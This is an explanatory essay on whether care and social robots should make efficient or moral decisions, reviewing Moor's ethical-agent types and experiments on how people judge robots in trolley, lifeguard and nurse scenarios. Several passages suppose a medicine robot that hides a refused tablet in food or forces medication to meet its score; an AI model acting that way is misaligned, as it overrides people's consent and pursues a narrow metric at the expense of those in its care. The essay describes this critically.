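# Should social robots make efficient decisions or moral ones?

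## What does it mean for a social robot to decide efficiently or morally?

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. A care robot is a social robot that assists either people who need care or their caregivers. Robots in care settings today include machines that lift patients or carry supplies, robotic arms that help people feed themselves, and companions such as the robot seal Paro. Only some of these are social robots in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in 2026, describes the use of robots in health care as being at the level of concept studies in real environments.

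Boch, Ryan and colleagues (2023) propose an ethical framework for care robots in *Beyond the Metal Flesh*. They report in the introduction that people do not seem to expect social robots to be moral, but to make the most efficient decision "regardless of social implications". Showing this would take experiments, but the claim's meaning depends on the words "efficient" and "moral", which an ordinary case helps to clarify.

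A care robot is doing the evening medicine round in a care home. Its designers chose to score it by the number of doses it gives per hour. One resident looks at her tablet and refuses to take it.

An efficient decision is the option that scores best on a stated task goal while using the least time or resources. If the goal is doses per hour, the efficient response is probably to leave at once, since nobody else gets a tablet while the robot stays at her chair. If the designers had instead chosen the share of prescribed doses that residents swallow, leaving would score poorly, and the most efficient option might be to keep pressing her or to hide the tablet in her yoghurt.

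A moral decision must also respect what one owes the people affected, even when this lowers the task score. When a care-home resident refuses medicine, official guidance already describes much of what human staff should do. *Managing medicines in care homes*, from NICE, the body that issues health and care guidance in England, tells staff to record the refusal and, if the resident will give one, her reason. They should also tell the prescriber if she agrees to this. PrescQIPP, which advises the health service on prescribing, adds that returning after a short interval may help, as long as staff respect her right to refuse. If the medicine is essential, staff should also find out whether she has the capacity to make the decision. If she lacks it, others may decide in her best interests, but NICE says they should still involve her as much as possible. A moral decision therefore involves more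 than obeying every "no", and most of these steps take time, which lowers a doses-per-hour score.

### Efficiency, utilitarianism and amorality

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing an efficient machine from a utilitarian one, and a utilitarian machine from one without morals. These are easy to confuse.

Efficiency describes how well a means serves a goal. YHEC's *Efficiency* (2016), a glossary entry from the York Health Economics Consortium, defines technical efficiency as achieving a single given objective in the best possible way. Its example is heart bypass surgery, where a hospital can try to get the most quality-adjusted survival from the operation or try to make the best use of staff, theatre time and medicines in performing it. Technical efficiency does not determine which objective to pursue. The same entry describes allocative efficiency as the optimal distribution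 of resources across competing objectives, which requires value judgements about how much each objective is worth relative to the others. A robot that maximises doses per hour is efficient only in the technical sense.

Utilitarianism is a moral theory, which Boch and colleagues describe as the view that an act is moral if it gives a better outcome to a greater number of people than the alternatives would. In its usual philosophical form, the goal is the largest total welfare, counting everyone's. A utilitarian robot on the medicine round would therefore have to count things that a doses-per-hour score almost entirely leaves out: the resident's distress if it pressed her, her trust in the staff next week, the medical risk of a missed dose, and the wait for residents further down the corridor.

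Efficient decisions are easy to confuse with utilitarian ones because both maximise something, and an engineer could in principle build a utilitarian robot by having it maximise welfare. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe a self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, when it cannot avoid a crash, swerves into the lane with the fewest because that maximises total happiness. They call this an explicit but simplistic utilitarian judgement. A car that made the same swerve to keep its maker's compensation payments low would be efficient but not utilitarian.

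In experiments on how people judge robots, a utilitarian choice is the option that saves or benefits more people, even by harming someone. A participant who favours that option for a robot has taken a position on a moral dilemma, so the answer does not show support for robots that ignore morality.

An amoral robot gives moral considerations no weight when it decides. Its behavior may still be acceptable, and nobody minds that a robot vacuum cleaner is amoral. An amoral robot can also be inefficient, as when a vacuum cleaner keeps circling a chair leg. Making a robot more intelligent would not necessarily give it moral values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Some philosophers dispute this, and a Kantian tradition expects better reasoning to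 bring better moral understanding. The dispute matters little for the medicine robot described here, because its designers set its score and gave it no means of revising it.

How an efficient robot treats people therefore depends heavily on its goal. If its only goal is to get residents to swallow the largest possible share of their doses, hiding a tablet in the food of a woman who has just refused it serves that goal, and the robot is efficient but immoral. A robot that returns empty trolleys to the pharmacy by the shortest clear route is efficient and harmless. If the goal is to bring a nurse as fast as possible whenever a resident refuses a medicine that she cannot safely miss, a more efficient robot is also morally better. In all these cases the robot ranks its options and takes the top one, and the moral difference comes from the people who chose the goal.

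Designers can help up to a point by choosing better goals. *Definitions of efficiency* (Palmer and Torgerson, 1999) describes health care as an intermediate product, a means to improved health. On that view, a robot that counts doses is counting the means, and a score based on health gained would be closer to the purpose of the round. But a health score could still favour hiding the tablet in the yoghurt, if the tablet works and the resident never finds out. Hiding it is wrong mainly because she refused it, not because of its effect on her health.

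### Constraints and the four principles of medical ethics

Boch and colleagues describe deontology as the view that some choices are morally forbidden however good their consequences. A deontological constraint is a rule that forbids such a choice. In care, the obvious candidate is a rule against overriding a valid refusal. A refusal is valid, roughly, when the person has the capacity to decide and understands what she is refusing.

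One natural way to build such a rule into a robot is to have it remove the forbidden options before scoring, then rank the rest. If a forbidden option would have scored best, the robot accepts a lower task score in order to act morally. The rule also gives incomplete guidance. It rules out the yoghurt, but it does not settle whether the robot should come back in ten minutes, call a nurse or move on.

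Medical ethics has a working vocabulary for the positive side of what carers owe, in the form of four principles:

- Beneficence is the obligation to contribute actively to a person's welfare, which asks for more than refraining from harm.
- Non-maleficence is the obligation not to injure people or leave them worse off.
- Autonomy means respect for persons as ends in themselves, including their freedom to decide about their own bodies.
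- Justice is the fair distribution of care and of its results, without discrimination between patients on personal characteristics.

Boch and colleagues trace the first two to the Hippocratic oath. For care robots, they add explainability, meaning that developers should explain a system's general rationale and the data behind it.

These principles conflict on the medicine round. The tablet would probably help the resident, which is a reason to try to persuade her. But her refusal is a reason to stop, and the people still waiting have a fair claim on the robot's time. Boch and colleagues accept that the four principles leave some cases unclear, such as triage and patients whose wishes are uncertain. Listing the principles in a specification is therefore not enough, because a person or a machine still has to weigh them in each case.

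### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A central question in machine ethics is how much of that weighing happens inside the robot. The field studies how to make machines behave morally and whether to try. The philosopher James Moor published its most familiar classification in 2006 and restated it for a general audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor gives the example of robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. A robot trolley that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the ward is another example, since somebody stays in pain longer if it arrives late. Formosa and Ryan note that the category is wide enough to include a kettle that can burn your hand, and they think the word "agent" makes little sense for such an object.

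An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, pays out the correct sum, which is consistent with honesty, but it has no representation of honesty. In a care home, a medicine robot would be an implicit ethical agent if its drawer stayed locked until the resident's wristband matched the prescription. So would a robot that closed the drawer, logged the event and alerted a nurse whenever a resident refused medicine. This second robot would treat the resident rather well without any representation of consent.

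Explicit ethical agents process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Formosa and Ryan compare them to a classic chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good move. An explicitly ethical care robot would represent duties to benefit the resident, avoid harm and respect her choices. It would estimate how a missed dose would affect her in particular, and use the duties and the estimate to decide whether to accept the refusal, return later or fetch a nurse. It might treat a refused vitamin pill and a refused heart drug differently even if no programmer had written a rule for either.

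A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Moor's standard example is a normal adult human, such as the nurse in the care home. A care robot would qualify only if it understood the refusal as she does and freely chose how to respond.

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral judgements without a person deciding each case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, add that its reasoning must aim at more than safety and security. Formosa and Ryan accordingly reserve the term for explicit and full agents.

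Impact agents and implicit agents are common, but it is harder to say whether explicit agents exist yet. Moor still called them futuristic in 2009. Formosa and Ryan, writing later, think that basic versions limited to one domain "seem buildable now", while general-purpose ones remain more distant. One of their early examples is MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors on conflicts between medical duties. The roboticist Alan Winfield takes a similar view in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, where he says that engineers are only just beginning to move to explicit agents and that a "huge gulf" separates those from full ones. Language models have since complicated the question, because they can produce moral advice on request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 comparison that found no significant difference in how people valued ethical advice from humans and from AI. It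 also cites work concluding that such models lack essential features of moral agency, partly because they do not generate their own norms.

Designers of care robots mostly have to decide whether to move from implicit to explicit ethical agents, since hardly anyone objects to building safe machines and nobody knows how to build a full ethical agent. Moor thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones not ambitious enough. But the boundary between implicit and explicit is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and the medicine robot shows why. "Log the refusal and leave" is an implicit design, and so, probably, is "log it and leave, unless the medicine is on the essential list, in which case call a nurse". If designers keep adding exceptions, and then replace them with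 a general weighing of harm against choice, the robot will become an explicit agent, though it would be hard to say which change made it one.

Designers can also choose not to let the robot make the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly is in such a situation, but its handlers train it to be safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. A medicine robot that passes every refusal to a nurse is in a similar position, though this takes up the nurse's time. A robot that decides by itself how to handle refusals has a moral role, even if its designers don't describe it that way.

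### What people expect, what robots can do, and what designers should build

Arguments about care robots easily mix up these questions, which require different kinds of evidence. Surveys and experiments can show what people expect of robots, but finding out what robots can do requires building and testing them. Moor proposed assessing a robot's ethical competence much as we assess a person's, by comparing its decisions with human ones or asking it for justifications. He preferred justifications because people often disagree about the right decision. However, a machine might produce a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it selected the action.

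What designers should build is a moral question, and a robot's competence does not settle it. Moor pointed out that a robot may be competent to choose someone's next meal, but that she would still, with good reason, want to choose it herself. But he also thought that a robotic system might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and with less bias than the people in charge did, and that this would have been an ethical argument for using one.

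What robots can do and what people expect of them both bear on what robots should do. No one has a duty to build something that cannot work. Expectations can matter morally too. If a resident assumes that the robot will drop the subject once she refuses, she has some claim that it will, or at least that somebody will warn her otherwise. But a finding that people expect efficient robots, even if it were sound, would not show that robots are unable to take account of a refusal, or that designers may leave refusals out. People might expect efficiency only because of the robots they have met so far, many of which are floor cleaners.

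## Do people expect robots to be efficient rather than moral?

The only source Boch and colleagues cite for their sentence about efficient robots is *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), an online study in which Americans judged what a fictional robot did in a coal mine. The sentence just before it draws on a 2020 review of social robots by Lambert and colleagues. According to Boch and colleagues, the review lists making decisions, holding conversations and reacting to social cues as expected qualities of social robots. Two of these are social abilities, so the review does not obviously support the idea that robots should decide "regardless of social implications".

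To expect something can mean to predict it, as a farmer expects rain, or to demand it, as a teacher expects homework. Someone could predict that robots will be ruthless and still demand that they not be. The mine study and its successors measure demands in two ways, through norm judgments and blame judgments. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) distinguishes the two. A norm judgment is about what an agent may or should do, and people can make it before anything has happened. A blame judgment comes afterwards and also takes into account whether the agent acted intentionally, whether it could have done otherwise and what its reasons were. People can therefore hold two agents to the same norm and still blame one more than the other for breaking it. A claim about what people expect of robots is mainly a claim about norms.

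### The runaway train

The mine story is a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. An "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", or a human repairman in the other version, is inspecting a railway switch in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the robot flips the switch, the train will slow down on a side rail and the four will live, but the train will kill a single miner working there with a headset on.

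Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They asked whether diverting the train was permissible, whether the agent's decision was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved. They concluded that people expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the repairman when it did not.

The permissibility figures are less striking than this suggests. Komatsu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, later reanalysed its first experiment using data from 127 people and found that 73.5% thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train, compared with 65.4% for the repairman. If there were no real difference, a sample this small would still show a gap at least that large about a third of the time (p = 0.36). They also mention that Scheutz and Malle repeated the original experiment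 in studies still unpublished in 2021, and that people in those studies held humans and robots to indistinguishable norms.

Evidence that people judge the wrongness of robots' and humans' decisions differently has also weakened. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues summarise the original finding in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023). People thought the robot's decision more wrong when it didn't divert the train, and the human's more wrong when he did. But Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) that their laboratory had since usually found this difference to be weak or absent.

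Later papers describe the findings on blame differently. According to the original summary, participants blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They also blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for leaving it, even though they generally thought he was allowed to divert it. Malle and Scheutz restate the result as people blaming a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, while Sundvall and colleagues report that the robot got equal blame for either choice. Both restatements compare the robot's two options with each other, and they can't both be right. The finding that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing is more dependable, and later experiments have reproduced it most often.

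### Is sacrificing the miner an efficient decision?

Even if the original result were solid and people did demand more strongly that robots sacrifice one person to save four, this would still be a utilitarian demand, and therefore a moral one.

The participants' explanations also support this conclusion. According to Malle and Scheutz, about 30% of people in the original studies dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent outright. Most of the others judged the robot by the same criteria as the repairman: how many people lived or died, whether acting or standing by was permissible, and whether the agent was able to choose.

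The share of people who reject the robot as a subject of moral judgment also depends on the question they are asked. In their second experiment, Komatsu and colleagues searched people's written explanations for remarks such as "just a robot", or for attempts to shift the blame to its designers. About 18% of those who had read about a robot made such a remark when explaining how much they blamed it, but fewer than 5% did so when explaining what it was permissible for the robot to do. So more people doubted that a robot can deserve blame than objected to holding it to a moral rule. However, the researchers had asked whether the act was "morally permissible", which invites a moral answer, so the result doesn't show that people would have raised morality unprompted.

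Malle and colleagues did not ask about efficiency. Their story gives no time or cost for either option, and it doesn't specify the task on which the robot's designers scored the robot. If the designers had scored it on switches inspected per hour, the efficient decision would have been to ignore the train and go on to the next switch. Diverting the train is efficient only if the goal is to save as many lives as possible, which is already a moral goal.

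Most participants in the first experiment thought the robot was allowed to divert the train, but this doesn't mean they expected it to or thought it had to.

The robot in the story repairs mines, doesn't talk to anyone and has nobody in its care. The study probably entered the literature on social robots because Malle and colleagues presented it as a first step towards research that could guide their design. That is a reasonable ambition, but judgments about killing one miner to save four others are a poor guide to whether a robot should hurry a frightened resident through her breakfast. People may accept a sacrifice when lives are at stake on both sides and reject a much smaller one when the only gain is that the robot finishes its round sooner.

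In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the robot almost twice as much for killing one miner to save four (an average of 42.4 points) as for letting the four die (23.7). This counts against even the most sympathetic reading of the sentence by Boch and colleagues. On that reading, "moral" could mean respecting limits, such as the limit against killing one person to help others, which people seem to relax for robots. The sentence would then be a loose paraphrase of the mine study, but it would also imply that people are content for a robot to break the limit. Robots differ from humans in these studies in the size of the gap between blame for killing one person and blame for standing by.

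### A robot's appearance and its judges' country

The original experiments described the robot only in words, so participants could picture it differently. Malle and Scheutz tested whether the robot's appearance mattered by illustrating the same story with one of four agents: a stationary AI system, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a human. Participants read identical text about the two robots.

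In their first experiment, 633 participants marked blame on a slider from none to the most possible. When the story was worded neutrally, people gave the human 47.9 points of blame for diverting the train and 27.8 for leaving it. They blamed the mechanical robot less for diverting the train (24.0) than for leaving it (31.4). They blamed the humanoid robot about 10 points more for diverting, and also blamed the AI system more for diverting. The difference between humans and mechanical robots disappeared when the story described diverting as directing the train "toward the single miner", which suggests that the difference depends on how vividly people imagine the victim.

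The second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to replicate the first. People blamed every agent, including the mechanical robot, more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. In the third, 423 participants read a new story in which the agent opens a chute and drops a heavy cart onto the track to slow the train. The earlier pattern returned weakly. When the story had a picture, the mechanical robot received 38.7 points of blame for doing nothing and 33.6 for acting, while the human received 32.2 and 49.9. Even this difference between the agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

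Malle and Scheutz suggest that people see a robot with a mechanical body as a rational, "utilitarian" machine that feels little guilt, and therefore blame it less for the sacrifice, but they did not measure this. The direct comparison between the mechanical and humanoid robots in the first experiment was also not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the claim that appearance matters rests on one robot differing from the human while the other did not. If the effect is real, it is a reason against applying the mine study to care, because designers often give social robots faces, voices and gestures, and people in these experiments judged human-looking robots most like humans.

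Komatsu and colleagues asked whether the results held only for Americans. They predicted that norms would differ between Japan and the United States. In earlier research, Japanese respondents were more reluctant to sacrifice one person for many, and researchers had linked this to relationships in Japan being more stable, so that harming someone has more serious consequences. This reason wouldn't apply to a robot, so Japanese participants should be more willing to permit the sacrifice by a robot than by a human. They predicted no difference in blame between the countries, because people work out causes, intentions and reasons in much the same way everywhere.

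They first gave the railway-switch story to 503 people in Japan. They then gave a chute story to people in both countries, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants in the final analysis. The chute story is more graphic than the switch story because a worker falls through with the load. The table shows how many people thought it permissible to sacrifice the one miner, along with the reanalysed figures from the original study.

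| Participants and story | Permissible for the robot | Permissible for the human |
|---|---|---|
| United States, switch (Malle and colleagues) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, switch (Komatsu and colleagues) | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| United States, chute (Komatsu and colleagues) | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Japan, chute (Komatsu and colleagues) | 50.6% | 39.7% |

Only the Japanese participants were reliably more likely to permit the action for the robot than for the human. The Americans in the chute experiment made almost no distinction, and slightly more of them permitted it for the human. The claim began with American data, but when researchers asked Americans about norms again, the difference between robots and humans disappeared.

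The results for blame held up better. In the chute experiment, people in the two countries combined blamed the robot and the human almost equally for acting (42.4 and 41.2), but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3). The pattern did not differ significantly between the countries, though the gap for doing nothing was not significant in the American sample alone. That gap was much clearer among people in either country who had said that sacrificing the miner was permissible and then learned that the agent had refrained. They blamed the robot nearly 17 points more than the human.

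### Why the option of doing nothing matters

These blame figures count against the utilitarian reading, because participants in the chute experiment blamed a robot that sacrificed the miner no less than a man who did the same. We would expect them to blame the robot less if they wanted robots in particular to save as many lives as possible. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which robots and humans got different amounts of blame only when they did nothing.

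In a trolley problem, the deontological choice (obeying the rule against killing) is also the choice to do nothing, so an experimenter can't tell which of the two people dislike. People can easily imagine why a repairman might freeze at the switch, and forgive him. A robot that freezes looks broken, or makes people wonder why anyone put it there. People might therefore blame a robot for doing nothing without holding any view about the greater good.

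Sundvall and colleagues designed a dilemma without this problem. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three drift apart in the water. A lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to rescue the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not all three. Either choice requires the lifeguard to act. Saving the two motorboaters is the utilitarian choice, while saving the fisherman respects what the researchers call folk justice, the feeling that the innocent should come before those who caused the accident.

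The research included seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey that about 19,000 people answered. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Participants therefore rated the robot lower for making the utilitarian choice, the opposite of what one would expect from the mine study.

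A rescue robot that considered only the number of people saved would always pick up the motorboaters. Of the scenarios in these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people want a robot to take the best-scoring option "regardless of social implications", and on the whole they did not.

The web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio, asked only about a robot. When the motorboaters were drunk, respondents rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman at 6.3 out of 7 on average, and of saving the motorboaters at 2.9. More than a third called saving the motorboaters "not acceptable at all". When a motor fault had caused the crash and nobody was to blame, the averages were 4.9 for saving the fisherman and 5.1 for saving the two motorboaters, so the extra life made very little difference. Visitors to a broadcaster's website are not a random sample, and everyone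 read about the drunk motorboaters first, which may have affected their answers about the motor fault. But these limitations alone are unlikely to explain the gap of more than three points when the motorboaters were drunk.

Two further experiments separated the effect of how many people were saved from the effect of their innocence by making the fisherman the drunk one in half of the stories. The 912 English-speaking participants rated the robot's decision to save the drunk fisherman and let two innocent people drown as the least acceptable of all, about 0.7 points below the same decision by a human. They judged the robot no more harshly than the human when it saved two drunk motorboaters instead of an innocent fisherman. In the Czech Republic, 811 participants judged the robot more harshly than the human in both cases, though the difference was about half as large when it saved the two motorboaters.

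In the last experiment, with 915 participants, the lone fisherman and the two motorboaters were equally innocent or equally drunk. Participants preferred saving the two, and they judged the robot more strictly than the human. A robot that saved the fisherman was rated about half a point lower than a human who did so, while robot and human received nearly the same rating for saving the two. People therefore still demand that robots save more people when doing nothing is not an option. This demand is milder than the one in the mine, because saving the motorboaters doesn't require killing anyone, so a person who firmly believes in deontological constraints could make the same choice.

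Sundvall and colleagues then pooled their experiments. Approval was 0.29 standard deviations lower for robot lifeguards than for human ones when they saved the guilty party, and a negligible 0.06 lower when they saved the innocent one. For both kinds of lifeguard, innocence affected approval more than the number of people saved did. Innocence also mattered more for robots than for humans, but this difference was not significant under an alternative statistical model. They conclude that people judge a robot more harshly than a human mainly when it breaks the moral norm that stands out most in the situation.

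It's less clear why their participants cared so little about numbers compared with people who read about trolleys, and the researchers leave this open. Saving two lives instead of one is a weaker reason than saving four or five instead of one, and people may give more weight to blame for an accident than to a rule against killing. The boating story is also ambiguous, since people could choose to save the fisherman to protect the innocent or to punish the drunk. The last experiment gives some indirect evidence that they wanted to protect the innocent. When all three were drunk, people still preferred to save the two, although saving the one would have punished more wrongdoers.

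The boating experiments also don't settle whether it helps a robot to seem human. In one, people judged an android with humanlike independent thought more harshly than other lifeguards for saving the motorboaters, but they didn't judge a simple floating drone especially harshly. When the researchers swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think independently and the android had the simple mind, people judged both robots more harshly than the human. In the mine studies, a humanlike body made people treat a robot more as they treat a human, but in the boating experiments both a humanlike body and a humanlike mind seemed to draw stricter judgment.

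### Harm, intention and perceived minds

People may expect different things of robots and humans because of what they think goes on inside a machine. Psychologists often describe perceived minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel, for instance, pain or guilt). People typically credit machines with moderate agency and very little experience.

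Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested both dimensions with 625 valid responses from people in Britain. Each participant read about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four machines, described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's actions were in nine short scenarios. In one she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, and in others she gives women lower pay rises or marks down minority applicants.

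The researchers then estimated how harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1, combine to produce a judgment of wrongness (W):

- For a human, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI.
- For a machine, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI.

The last term in each equation is the extra wrongness of intentional harm. For a pure accident with the greatest possible harm (H = 1, I = 0), the equations give a wrongness of 0.37 for a human and 0.53 for a machine. For a fully intended act that harms nobody (H = 0, I = 1), they give 0.53 for a human and 0.42 for a machine. People judged machines more harshly than humans for accidents, but less harshly for bad intentions.

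People judged machines more like humans when they perceived the machines as having more agency. In the researchers' simplified equations, the worst possible accident scores 0.58 for a low-agency machine and 0.41 for a high-agency one. Perceived experience had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also report that people give more weight to intention when a machine has high agency, but this result depends on the simplified equations, which leave out a term that was significant in only one of their two regression models. With the term included, agency barely changes the weight on intention at a typical level of harm in one model and reduces it in the other. The finding about harm holds in both models.

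Zhang and colleagues call the way people judge machines consequentialist, meaning that people decide whether an act was wrong largely by its outcome. Participants held the harm a machine did against it, including harm from doing a job unfairly, so the label doesn't imply that people want machines to be efficient. A system that sorts university applications quickly and marks down minorities may be very efficient. If people judge it mainly by the harm it causes, its designers can't expect much credit for good intentions.

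Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited because it comes from a British sample reading short texts. They add that their results concern people who read about a machine's actions, not people in direct contact with one. A care-home resident who meets the same robot every morning can judge it on much more than a paragraph about its capacities.

### Reluctance to let machines make moral decisions

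The phrase "not expected to be moral" might refer to another finding. Sundvall and colleagues report that Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people generally consider robots less suitable than humans to make moral decisions, whatever the type of decision or its outcome. Sundvall and colleagues think one cause may be that people see robots as having weaker emotional capacities. Their own pooled data also show a small general penalty, with approval of robots' decisions 0.17 standard deviations lower than approval of humans' decisions.

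People can prefer that a robot not make a moral decision and still judge it severely when it makes a bad one. Similarly, a patient may not want a medical student to operate on her, but if the student operates anyway, she is unlikely to accept a lower standard of surgery. Neither this reluctance nor the severe judgment means that people want the robot to ignore morality. Reluctance is a more natural reason to have a care robot call a nurse than to have it maximise doses per hour.

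Reluctance also seems to grow with a robot's independence. In an experiment by Złotowski and colleagues (2017), which Sundvall and colleagues describe, people watched videos of robots and found them more threatening if they had heard that the robots could make their own decisions rather than only follow human commands. A robot designed to reason about ethics by itself may therefore make people more uneasy, even if its decisions improve.

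People do tend to favour utilitarian robots when the robots only give advice. Starr and colleagues (2021), as Sundvall and colleagues summarise them, compared human and robot advisers in a variant of the trolley problem. People found the robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended sacrificing one person to save more. When advisers recommended against the sacrifice, people considered the human ones more ethical and less blameworthy than the robots. This study may have the same weakness as the mine study, since its scenario also offers a choice between acting and doing nothing. People who dislike a robot for doing nothing may also dislike one for recommending it.

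The same tendency appears in research on self-driving cars, where Awad and colleagues (2018) found that people across the world prefer a car to save the most lives in an unavoidable crash, even if its passengers die. But a military experiment by Malle and colleagues (2019) fits less well with the idea that people want a machine to complete its task. In the scenario, a human pilot or an AI had orders to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally in both cases, and less than they blamed the pilot for disobeying. If they had mainly wanted the AI to finish the mission, they should have blamed it more for disobeying.

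None of these experiments offered people a choice between a quick robot and a considerate one. A direct test would have to describe an ordinary care task, vary how long the robot takes and how it treats the person, and ask what it should do before revealing what it did. It would also need a human carer for comparison and no option of doing nothing. Laakasuo and colleagues (2022) came closest to studying care by asking people to judge robot nurses that forcibly medicated a patient or refused to do so. But a forced injection is an extreme case, and we can infer little from it about whether people would let a robot fall ten minutes behind on its round to find out why a resident doesn't want her tablet.

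## How do people judge a robot nurse when a patient refuses medicine?

When a patient refuses medicine, a care robot may only be able to complete its task by overriding her. Human care workers face the same problem. In *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, an interview study, some workers say staff used to think a refusal warranted an incident report but now treat it as the resident's choice, though they still consider it risky. One worker explains the benefits of the medicine and then respects the resident's answer, because insisting would agitate the resident.

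Two research groups have tested whether the public wants the same from a robot. In one group's story, the robot tells the patient she has to take the medicine, and in the other's, it forces the patient to take it.

### A robot that insists

In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 524 adults, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, who each read one version of a short story online. In the story, set in 2035, Lena is either a nurse or a nursing robot who provides home care for a woman with a physical illness and no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena tells her either that taking it benefits her immunity and stamina or that not taking it harms them. Lena then either respects the decision or says, "I do not accept your decision, you will have to take the medication."

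This makes eight versions of the story, each read by 60 to 72 people. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) in brackets. An effect size here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal / insists | Lena is human / a robot |
|---|---|---|
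| Moral acceptance | 5.16 / 4.54 (0.082) | No significant difference (0.002) |
| Moral responsibility | No significant difference (0.001) | 4.44 / 3.30 (0.116) |
| Warmth | 4.88 / 3.39 (0.246) | 4.28 / 3.98 (0.014) |
| Competence | 4.83 / 5.14 (0.016) | No significant difference (0.002) |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 / 5.37 (0.013) | No significant difference (below 0.001) |

Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal than to insist, and they held the robot to the same standard as the nurse. Among those who read about the robot, acceptance averaged 5.07 when it respected the refusal and 4.54 when it insisted (effect size 0.032). Participants held the robot less responsible than the nurse, but that is a separate question from which decision they preferred.

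Participants moderately preferred the robot to respect the refusal. The robot that insisted still had an average acceptance score of 4.54, above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not condemn it. The acceptance score combined 16 statements, including that Lena is "nice" and "sympathetic", so it overlaps with warmth, the rating on which the two decisions differed most. Some of the difference in acceptance may therefore reflect Lena's manner more than her decision.

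Participants also rated Lena as slightly more competent and trustworthy when she insisted. When she described the benefits of taking the medicine, trust averaged 5.54 if she insisted and 5.01 if she gave way. When she described the harm of not taking it, her decision made no difference to trust. What she told the patient had no significant effect on the other ratings.

### A robot that uses force

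Soares and colleagues adapted their story from a harsher one in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022). The earlier story is also set in 2035, but in a Finnish university hospital, where a patient in compulsory treatment refuses medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, again either a human or a robot, that the patient must take it. The nurse knows, from experience or from a medical database, that the medicine is not absolutely necessary for the patient's well-being. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and respects the patient's wishes. The story doesn't describe how the nurse uses force.

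Participants rated the nurse's behaviour on ten statements that described it as, for example, morally right, necessary, insensitive or inhumane. The researchers averaged the ratings into a single approval score from 1 to 7. They ran four main experiments, three of which added another variation to the story.

| Participants | Added variation | How much lower approval of forcing was for the robot than for the human |
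|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | None | 0.97 points |
| 981 members of an online panel | Nurse is competent or incompetent | 0.58 points if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 268 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Patient is unchanged or dies the next day | 0.56 points if unchanged, 0.70 if the patient dies |
| 500 members of an online panel | Supervising doctor is human or an AI | Significantly lower (p < 0.001) |

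These samples add up to about 1,880 people, although the abstract gives a total of 2,150. In every experiment, people approved less of a robot forcing medicine on a patient than of a human doing so. When the nurse respected the patient's will, they generally approved of the robot and the human about equally. The one clear exception was that people were more lenient towards an incompetent robot that disobeyed the physician than towards an incompetent human who did.

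In the added variations, people objected to a robot forcing medicine on a patient just as clearly when its colleagues praised its precision, which counts against the explanation that they assumed robots are clumsy. The objection also did not depend on whether the patient came to harm. However, people approved less of the nurse's decision when the patient died the next day, even though the story did not link the death to the medicine.

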